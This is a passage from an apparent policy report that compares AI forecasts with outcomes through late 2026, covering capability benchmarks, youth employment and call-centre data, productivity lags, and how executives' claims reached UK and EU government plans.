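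People who follow METR closely did better. One forecast from early 2026 put the 50% horizon at 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later a new model reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* concluded that the forecast was too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to that forecast, although it comes from a different set of tasks. In a rough poll, about ten METR staff gave an average chance of 68% to passing 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% to passing 32 hours. The November figure falls between those two horizons.

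The panel's 2050 date for AGI is usually quoted too loosely. It is the median expert's estimate of when AGI will arrive if it arrives before 2100, and the median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. The panel's answers therefore imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and roughly a 40% chance, half of 80%, by 2050. The implied chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

Despite such large errors, the panel changed its view of AI's wider impact only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute asks members to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. That change may be too small, but it can be consistent with large errors about capabilities, because impact also depends on adoption.

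One question in the panel's first survey drew serious criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and offered no option slower than "slow". Yet in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. Critics said this made fast progress look like the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that panellists were choosing the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower.

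The second criticism was harder to answer. The institute had reported a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, which is a predicted vote share rather than a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure of the win, and two people who gave the institute the same percentage could likewise have had very different levels of confidence in it. The institute corrected its wording, and now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Nobody can convert that figure into the odds of rapid progress, so planners should remove the older "23% chance" from any briefing that includes it.

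### Todd's scoring and the AI 2027 scenario

Todd scored forecasts from several groups in October 2026. He had argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not a neutral judge, but he included his own misses. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster progress than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

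AI researchers' forecasts on the same subject were poor. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize standard, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

AI revenue, as well as test scores, surprised forecasters. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by December, however, looks too high. Customers' spending on AI is some evidence of adoption, but it doesn't show that they produce more with it.

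Todd attributes his errors to two assumptions. After progress sped up in 2024, he assumed the future rate would be about halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also assumed that test scores rise in equal steps. When improvement is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that is doubling can look flat until shortly before it jumps.

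The *AI 2027* scenario was more accurate than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts and found that progress on the measurable ones was at about 65% of the predicted pace. A July update raised this to about 75%. At those rates, something the scenario predicted for two years after its publication would take 32 to 37 months. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

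Other assessments of the scenario differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google observed in real work. Overall, the scenario's forecasts have been slightly too slow on money, somewhat too fast on benchmarks and, by Naam's figures, far too fast on how soon AI would complete ordinary research tasks unaided. A department that wants to use the scenario's dates should first check which of these three measures its own plan depends on.

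### Why another scorecard finds mostly misses

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, appears to reach the opposite result. Its September issue listed 11 well-known predictions, of which five had been settled. Only one of the five was correct, the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, one by Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code, and a 2016 claim about radiologists by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

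The choice of claims explains much of the difference. AI Forecast Ledger looks for the "loudest public predictions", and predictions usually attract attention by being extreme. Todd mostly used forecasts from panels, where people answer a fixed list of questions whether or not their answers are exciting. The two also cover different kinds of event. AI Forecast Ledger judged Hinton's claim by whether the number of radiologists had fallen, which is an economic effect, whereas nearly all of Todd's questions were about capability or revenue.

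Strict due dates account for much of the rest. If ten people each predicted an event within two years and all ten events happened after three, the website would record ten misses. Todd would call the forecasts slightly optimistic, because he allows up to three times the stated period. Musk's claim of April 2024 gave AI about 20 months, so it was a miss on 1 January 2026, but under Todd's rule it is too early to call it badly wrong until April 2029.

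The method that suits a government depends on how much harm a delay would cause. A research council that funds work on AI safety loses little if a capability arrives a year late, but a department that has already cut the staff whom the AI was going to replace needs the strict method. Five settled claims are too few for a reliable success rate, because judging one more of them correct would raise it from 20% to 40%.

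### The sceptics' record

Sceptics also make forecasts, but people check them less often. Luu examined the predictions of Ed Zitron, one of the AI industry's most widely cited critics, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were pushing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, revenue rose by 15% and 23% at Google's parent company, and by 17% and 18% at Microsoft.

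Luu also checked the reasoning, since a sensible argument can lead to a wrong forecast. Zitron's evidence about Meta included a fall in Facebook's users that seems to have come from an outside traffic estimate, while Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. Luu had earlier checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found them mostly wrong too, so Luu doesn't audit only one side. But this review covers only one critic, and the growth of these companies is weak evidence of what AI can do.

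In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast the kind of mathematical progress that came in 2026. Todd recalls that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was right about Musk's date for 2025 but wrong about mathematics. Someone who always expects delay will be right about most bold forecasts but will miss the few advances that arrive early.

### Which capability claims have come true

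The table below covers the capability claims from the previous section, plus one of OpenAI's goals. It leaves out the claims about jobs.

| Claim | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | around the end of 2025 | missed |
| Zuckerberg: AI that can work as a mid-level engineer | end of 2025 | late, and only partly true |
| Altman: first AI agents join the workforce | end of 2025 | the agents came, but the wider claim missed its date |
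| OpenAI: an automated "research intern" | September 2026 | met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Von der Leyen: AI approaches human reasoning | end of 2026 | true in mathematics and programming |
| Altman: models that do things people cannot | 2030 | came true in 2026 |
| Musk: AI superhuman at anything digital | end of 2027 | open |
| Legg: "Minimal AGI" | end of 2027 | open |
| Hassabis: AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 | open |
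| Altman: AGI | January 2029 | open |
| Musk: AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | about mid-2031 | open |

Altman's claim about models that do things people can't is the clearest success, and it came true more than three years early. The Millennium Prize result came in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians might have solved some of them eventually, but they had been trying for decades.

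Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026 has a few weeks left to run. "Approaches" is a low standard, and AI has already met it in mathematics, though METR's judgement tasks show that it hasn't done so everywhere. Even so, 2026 was a much better estimate than 2050, the date she said officials had once assumed.

Zuckerberg's claim is harder to judge. METR estimated that the leading model at the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours and 20 minutes, with a plausible range of roughly three to 12 hours. A mid-level engineer handles projects that last weeks and depend on knowing the company's code. By November 2026 models could match skilled people on many well-specified coding tasks, but OpenAI's 75% failure rate on complex work suggests they still couldn't do the whole job.

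In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own assessment, it had reached its research intern goal on time. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The figure of 46% on tasks of two to four hours came two months later. The two results are compatible, because a system can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at about half of those that take a few hours. The 46% figure would matter more to anyone planning to leave an agent unsupervised. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

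## How fast economic effects have arrived

By late 2026, AI capabilities had exceeded most forecasts, but economists still disagreed about whether AI had changed employment or productivity at all. The clearest sign of change is among young people looking for their first office jobs.

### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

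Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. News reports usually quote this 19% shortfall rather than the actual fall of 11%. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6%.

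Firms mostly made the change by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate, and the rate fell at least as much in jobs highly exposed to AI as in other jobs. A government that prepares only for mass layoffs would miss this, because layoff counts don't include people who never get a first job.

The study can't show that AI caused the shortfall. Exposure describes an occupation and doesn't record whether an employer used AI, so anything else that hurt the same occupations would look the same in the data. The shortfall remained when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors left out technology firms and computing jobs, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. It fell from 18 percentage points to nine when they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. That drop is hard to interpret because AI is good at the kind of knowledge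 that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect.

A bigger problem is that the gap nearly disappears in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. The study's summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), also reports that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the economists set up the calculation.

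Two findings do point towards AI. The shortfall kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later. The falls are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask the chatbot Claude to do a task for them rather than help them with it. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

### Hiring in France and Canada

In France, hiring has also fallen sharply, but employment has changed much less. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues and published by the French central bank, uses official records of people starting and ending permanent jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) gives the figures for 21- to 29-year-olds. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires in this age group fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations, or about 75,000 a year, and by 7.5% in the least exposed.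 But the number of permanent contracts ending also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

Suppose that before ChatGPT 100 young people a year joined the most exposed occupations and 100 left. After these changes 72 would join and 77 would leave, so the number employed would fall by five a year. A minister who took "28% fewer hires" to mean 28% fewer jobs would greatly overestimate the loss. Hiring could also have fallen because fewer people left, which gives employers fewer vacancies to fill whether or not they use AI.

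The French researchers also compared firms by how much AI they said they used, which the American study couldn't do. Total employment did not differ significantly between heavy users and other firms. This comparison is better evidence of AI's own effect, but firms choose whether to adopt AI. If growing firms adopt it sooner, their growth could hide jobs that AI has removed. The same objection applies to a euro-area survey reported by Banque de France (2026), in which manufacturers and service firms that use AI more also expect to add more jobs.

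Statistics Canada was more sceptical that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affected the whole labour market. AI could still have made the decline worse in some occupations.

Official bodies draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. A European Central Bank article (ECB 2026) says that AI has already shifted jobs between American occupations. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor 2026) says that studies can't yet determine the total effect. Like the American and French studies, an Irish government report covered in Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs* says that employers have adjusted mainly by changing whom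 they hire.

Layoff announcements are weaker evidence than any of these studies. US technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by late May 2026, and several cited AI. But US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, and DG Trésor warns that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons.

### Call centres

Altman once said that AI would leave customer support "totally gone", but outsourcing in the Philippines has continued to grow, according to Sellers (2026) in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. Call centres are a good test of how fast AI's economic effects arrive, since the work is mostly conversation and the savings are obvious. *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a human agent at $2 to $10 a call, against pennies for an AI.

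The call centre industry is shrinking, though slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) finds that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow in step with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release they stalled or declined while other office work kept growing.

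That comparison makes a general recession an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI chatbots from the effects of older ways of avoiding calls, such as apps and online forms, or of cost-cutting that companies would have done anyway. Revelio Labs estimates headcounts largely from online professional profiles, which many call-centre workers don't have.

The Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This growth is compatible with a global decline. Revelio Labs says the decline began in high-income countries, so companies may be moving work to the Philippines while they automate some of it. The Philippine figure also includes other kinds of office work. Even so, the global decline of 5.3% in nearly three years is far smaller than "totally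 gone" would imply.

### Adoption, hours saved and productivity

Many firms now use AI, but far fewer say that it has made them more productive. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, 67% of those with 20 or more staff used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Of these users, 31% said they had already seen productivity gains, which is about one firm in five overall. The survey counted firms that were only experimenting as users, which may explain why the French Treasury still called adoption "modest" that June. The surveyed firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderate loss of jobs over the next three years.

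Surveys of workers also find modest time savings. In November 2024 Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked Americans how much time generative AI had saved them in the previous week. Users reported saving 5.4% of their work hours, or about two hours and ten minutes in a 40-hour week. The average saving across all workers, including those who didn't use it, was 1.4%.

Saved time raises output only if people use it productively. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users said they saved about 3% of their time, but their pay and recorded hours barely changed, and Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Both surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how much time AI saves now. They still show that saving time may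 have little effect on pay or recorded hours.

If AI were adding half a percentage point a year to American productivity growth, it could take years to distinguish the gain from swings in the national figures. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, by the first official estimate, but by only 1.9% over the year to that quarter.

AI companies' revenue beat most forecasts, but at least one large customer has had doubts. In May 2026 Fortune reported that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in four months, and that its chief operating officer was questioning whether the spending was worth it.

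### Building data centres and using AI

An AI boom can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive, because GDP counts investment when companies make it. Suppose firms spend £10 billion on data centres in 2027, including £6 billion on imported chips. Imports don't count towards GDP, so the spending adds £4 billion. If the firms spend the same amount in 2028, GDP stays at the higher level but doesn't grow any further from this spending. If they stop in 2029, GDP falls by £4 billion, other things being equal. By contrast, an insurer that uses AI to handle 5% more claims with the same staff keeps that gain in later years.

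The investment effect has been large in the United States. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. The economy might still have grown without AI, since much of the equipment was imported and the spending may have raised interest rates and electricity prices for other businesses. A finance minister would also be wrong to treat that growth as proof that AI was raising productivity.

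Insee (2026), from the French statistics office, separates the effects of investing in AI from the effects of using it. It warns that a sharp fall in AI investment would badly damage the American economy, though it cites the International Monetary Fund's view that the risk of a bubble is lower than in the dot-com boom. It also identifies computer programming as one industry where using AI may already have had an effect. Employment there has recently fallen while the value the industry produces has risen, in both France and the United States. This is consistent with a productivity gain, though programming is also the field where AI is strongest.

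### Altman and Amodei revise their views

On 26 May 2026 Altman told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to Rogelberg's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (2026). He said he had tried letting AI answer all his messages but had gone back to writing some himself, because people care about dealing with other people. eWeek's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' Predictions* (2026) reports that he did not rule out job losses later, but doubted there would be the "jobs apocalypse" that some AI companies talk about.

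In August he went further. TechSpot reports that he told the podcaster David Senra that the economy "has so much inertia", with people buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He was talking about how fast the economy changes, so his remarks are compatible with the rapid progress in AI capability that year.

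Amodei's change of view is less clear. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Rogelberg presents this as an admission that he was wrong, but Amodei didn't withdraw his earlier warning, and the period it covers runs until May 2030. Rogelberg's article also says the warning was about half of all white-collar jobs, when it was about half of entry-level ones.

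His new argument depends on how much demand grows. If 100 translators each become ten times as productive, ten are enough to meet the same demand, and all 100 keep their jobs only if customers want ten times as much translation. Cheaper translation would certainly attract new customers, but nobody knows whether demand would grow tenfold. Demand would probably grow more for software than for tax returns. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that cheaper calls were expanding the call-centre business. Later figures from Revelio Labs suggest that demand has not grown enough to protect call-centre jobs worldwide.

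Critics have suggested that the two men softened their tone because of public opinion, or because their companies were about to sell shares. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing share sales in May 2026, and Altman complained in August that the industry had frightened people with talk of mass job losses. But Altman's new view also fits the evidence. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no significant change since 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long workers from jobs exposed to AI stay unemployed.

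Before a share sale, executives have reasons both to predict fast economic change and to be cautious. Saying that the economy will change slowly normally lowers the price investors will pay, but lawyers advise executives to be careful with forecasts because investors can sue over misleading ones. Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026. If the sale explains the softer tone of its CEO, Dario Amodei, his starker warnings should return now that it is over.

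### What economists expect by 2030

Altman's explanation is close to what many economists already believed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists saw a 47% chance of moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days and manage complex business roles. They saw a 14% chance of rapid progress, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. The AI experts gave the two scenarios a combined chance of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

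Yet the economists expected American growth of only about 2.5% a year, a little above most official forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast was 3.5%, a rate the United States last sustained over a decade from 1992 to 2001. In that scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030 and to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline. Their median unemployment forecast was 6%, well below Amodei's 10–20%.

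These medians are very uncertain. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7% a year. Some worried that wars, ageing populations and a shortage of chips or electricity would limit growth, while others thought scientific breakthroughs could raise it far more.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that most of the disagreement between the experts' forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. New test results are therefore unlikely to settle the argument. METR's horizon of up to 27 hours is not far from the 40-hour coding tasks in the moderate scenario, but an economist who expects a long lag before economic effects appear can accept that result without changing a growth forecast.

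### Electric motors and the long wait for productivity

Many of the surveyed economists cited electricity and other earlier technologies that took decades to raise productivity. The best-known account is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. He wrote it when economists were puzzled that computers had not yet raised measured productivity.

Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not reach half until the early 1920s. Before electricity, one large steam engine turned a factory's overhead shafts, and belts carried power from them to each machine. Owners put the machines that needed the most power near the shafts and built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short. All the shafts turned whenever any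 machine was running.

At first many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also stop one machine without stopping the others.

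An owner usually needed a new factory to get those gains, and the old one still made money. Power from the grid also had to become cheap enough, and architects and engineers had to learn the new designs. Manufacturing productivity did not speed up until the 1920s, when its annual growth rate was about five percentage points higher than in the previous decade. David attributed about half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

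The delay was partly due to low early adoption. If a new method raises output by 20% but only 5% of factories use it, total output rises by 1%. At 50% use, it rises by 10%. A technology can therefore greatly benefit its first users while barely changing national figures.

An office that uses AI to write the same report faster is like a factory that attached an electric motor to its old drive shafts. The bigger saving may come from dropping the report or merging the departments that pass it along. These changes require spending on clean records, new software and retraining. Accountants count much of this as a current expense rather than an investment, so measured productivity can fall at first.

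Unreliability is a separate cause of delay. If an AI gets each step of a ten-step process right 95% of the time, it completes the whole process correctly only about 60% of the time, so someone still has to check the work. *Where will call center workers go* gives this kind of unreliability as the main reason automation has been slow, and notes that some companies dismissed call-centre staff and soon hired them back. Customers also strongly prefer to deal with a person. Regulation causes further delay where the law requires a qualified person to sign a decision, or leaves it unclear who pays for a mistake.

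These barriers will fall at different speeds. A better model may solve a reliability problem within months, but it can't change a licensing law or cancel a ten-year software contract. A planner needs to know which barrier is holding up a particular use before applying David's forty years to AI.

### Whether AI agents will shorten the lag

The strongest reason to expect AI's economic effects to arrive sooner than electricity's did is that an AI agent can do some of the work of its own adoption, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. An agent can write the code that connects two old databases or move records into a new system. It can also use existing software through the same screens as a person, so an employer may not need to rebuild everything first. Adopting AI for office work also doesn't require a new building.

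New firms could also shorten the lag. A start-up that organises its work around AI from the beginning doesn't have to persuade existing departments to change, and if it is much cheaper, it can take customers from older firms. US business applications are well above their pre-pandemic level, and the Brynjolfsson study cites early evidence that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior teams. The study's payroll data over-represents large, established firms, so it could miss some of this change.

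But the agents of 2026 still failed at most complex tasks without help, and someone has to decide what they may access and take responsibility for their mistakes. Altman's point about inertia applies to start-ups too, since a start-up selling cheaper insurance still has to persuade people to leave their current insurer. A short lag is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is more about agents' abilities than about how employers have used them.

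If agents are shortening the lag, the share of AI-using firms that report productivity gains should rise quickly from the 31% in the French survey. Output per hour should also start to rise in exposed industries beyond programming, such as insurance and accounting, without total output falling. Job cuts alone wouldn't be enough to show a shorter lag, because an industry also cuts staff when it loses customers.

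In the labour market, the shortfall among young workers should spread to people in their thirties and forties, and more people should lose jobs they already have. Economists could see this soon after it begins, because the Stanford team now updates its main payroll results monthly. Productivity figures will take longer to show an effect, and economists will have to separate out the contribution of data-centre spending. If agents keep improving through 2027 and none of these measures changes, the long lag will be the better explanation.

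## How a claim reaches a government plan

A forecast about AI often reaches a government plan in five steps. An executive makes a claim, officials and outside advisers summarise it, and a minister puts the summary in a speech. A strategy document then builds on the speech, and a department attaches a target or a sum of money. Payroll studies and test results seldom go straight to a cabinet.

The claim can change along the way even if everyone is honest. Suppose the head of an AI company says there is a 30% chance that AI will be able to do most of a clerk's tasks by 2029. A briefing shortens this to "AI could do most clerical work by 2029". The minister tells a conference that AI "will transform office work this decade", the strategy promises to prepare for the transformation, and the finance ministry asks for £500 million of clerical savings in 2030. The briefing left out the probability,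 and the speech left out the definition. If the 30% was right, and AI able to do the tasks would bring the full savings at once, the department should have expected £150 million.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar loss of doubt in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the test data knew its weaknesses. Managers and politicians who relied on the missiles but didn't test them were more certain that the missiles would hit their targets. This "certainty trough", as MacKenzie called it, would explain why caveats disappear as claims pass from the people who test AI to the ministers who talk about it. It explains the first step less well, since some of the people who build AI, such as Musk, are among the most certain.

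### Britain's £47 billion estimate

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) went through most of these steps. Keir Starmer's government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to review how Britain could benefit from AI, then agreed to take forward all 50 of his recommendations, as BusinessCloud reported. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented the plan to the House of Commons and called AI "the technology set to define our shared future economic and social progress".

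The main forecast behind the plan was economic, and Raconteur traces it to the International Monetary Fund, which estimated that AI could raise British productivity by 1.5 percentage points a year. The UK government wrote in its press release that the gains could be worth "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade "if fully realised". The government stated a condition and an upper limit but gave no probability. Raconteur's summary keeps "could" but omits the condition and the limit.

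The £47 billion figure is also ambiguous. It is roughly 1.5% of Britain's annual output, so it seems to be what each year of faster growth would add. After ten such years, output would be about 16% higher than otherwise, a gain of more than £400 billion in the tenth year alone. A reader who took the figure to mean a steady £47 billion a year would expect only about a tenth of that gain.

The plan produced concrete commitments, including "AI Growth Zones" where data centres get faster planning permission. A year later, the UK government justified the plan in a progress report by citing the speed of AI progress. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* the same month, Kyle's successor, Kendall (2026), said Britain was "in a race for the future". That phrase contains no specific outcome, date or probability.

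### The Commission's evidence for "next year"

In May 2025, von der Leyen said the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning "already next year". This claim is easier to trace because people asked for its source. In November 2025, a group of scientists and other experts published an open letter asking her to retract it. The Commission had by then answered a request for the documents behind the claim, saying that it drew on its staff's professional knowledge and a review of the scientific literature. But according to the letter, the evidence the Commission gave included statements by Amodei, Altman and Huang, which the signatories dismissed as marketing by people with a financial interest.

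The date therefore seems to have been based largely on executives' statements. Commission staff may also have drawn on their own knowledge, but nobody outside the Commission can check that.

The executives had also been more careful than von der Leyen. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei listed the abilities of what he called "powerful AI" and wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Huang said in March 2024 that AI might pass any human test within five years, and that the date for AGI depended on the definition. Altman's January 2025 post gave no date for AGI. Von der Leyen's "next year" matches the earliest date Amodei thought possible, but she presented it as what the Commission expected and reduced his list of abilities to "human reasoning".

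The 2050 date in her comparison is close to the median in surveys of AI researchers, such as the 2047 that Grace and colleagues found. If it came from such a survey, she compared a middle estimate from one group with the earliest estimate from another, which exaggerates how much expectations had moved.

The signatories had good reason to object to the evidence, but the forecast has been more accurate than they expected, at least for mathematics and programming. A planner in May 2025 could not have known from the material the Commission cited that the forecast would be this accurate.

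Two months after the speech, the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, with more of the money left uncommitted at the start. Von der Leyen had used the AI forecast to argue for this kind of flexibility. She also had other reasons, including the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, so the forecast may have made no difference to the proposal.

### Burnham's first four months

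When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister in July 2026, he came to office with a long list of plans in which the speed of AI progress played little part.

Early that month the columnist Naughton (2026) wrote in *The six principles of AI* that if Burnham had thought much about AI, he had "been keeping it to himself". Burnham's advisers were thinking about it, though mainly about who would own it. On the same day, UnHerd (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that his team planned to revamp the national AI strategy and move it away from what they called a "US-centric model".

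The trade publication Capacity had reported a plan to abolish the technology department and move its work to a stronger business department. Burnham did this on taking office, and peers immediately asked what would happen to AI funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). But he also arranged for AI policy to be represented in cabinet. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reports that Narayan, AI minister under Starmer, would now attend cabinet meetings while working in both the Cabinet Office and the new business department.

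On the steps of Downing Street, Burnham also promised a ten-year plan for the country. Gopal (2026) wrote in *The Lead Untangles* that the plan was meant to reverse the centralisation of political power and the privatisation of the economy since the 1980s. In November there were doubts about its date and ambition. Burnham first accepted that it might not appear in December, according to Lynch and Lloyd (2026) in *10-year plan will lay out 'clear vision for Britain', says Andy Burnham*. Six days later he said that it would, with more detail on a national care service, according to Taylor, Meakin-Durrant and Thompson (2026) in *Ten-year plan for Britain to be published before Christmas, Burnham says*.

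A plan that runs to 2036 ends after all the executives' open claims fall due, the latest being Musk's in about mid-2031. A government that leaves AI out of such a plan is also making a forecast, usually without giving it a probability. A care service, for example, would find it much easier to recruit staff if AI had left many office workers looking for jobs, and a government that ignores this possibility is assuming it won't happen.

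Pressure grew in Parliament during the autumn. On 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The next day, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry. Yet a week later, three months into his government, Burnham was still looking for an AI adviser to fill a gap in the Downing Street policy unit, according to a *Guardian* report relayed in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026). Such advisers are one of the usual routes by which forecasts reach a prime minister, and this one's job would include preparing for AI's effects on graduate employment.

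### From the weekend calls to a cabinet committee

On Friday 27 November 2026, hackers attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. On Saturday Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis. On Sunday the AI Security Institute (2026), the government's body for testing AI, wrote to Burnham about the risks. On Monday he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees and questions the prime minister several times a year.

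The Liaison Committee transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), shows how suddenly the subject had gained attention. Burnham told MPs to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". He said the prospect of AI building better AI without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". He had also begun to hear calls for a change of "posture" while preparing for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of attacks carried out with AI's help in November than over the previous six months put together.

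That last comparison means November's total was more than six times the monthly average for the previous half-year. This is a large rise in reports, but some organisations may have begun to look for signs of AI in attacks they would earlier have recorded as ordinary. Burnham gave no numbers for either period, so his statement would fit five reports in the previous six months and six in November, or 500 and 600.

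*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a longer extract from the session, in which Burnham described who had persuaded him. He named the institute, other leaders, and the AI laboratories, "including Anthropic". He said people at the laboratories had told him that "intervention is needed". Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the business committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Executives were therefore an important source for Burnham, as they had been for von der Leyen, but he also had advice from a public body that tests models itself.

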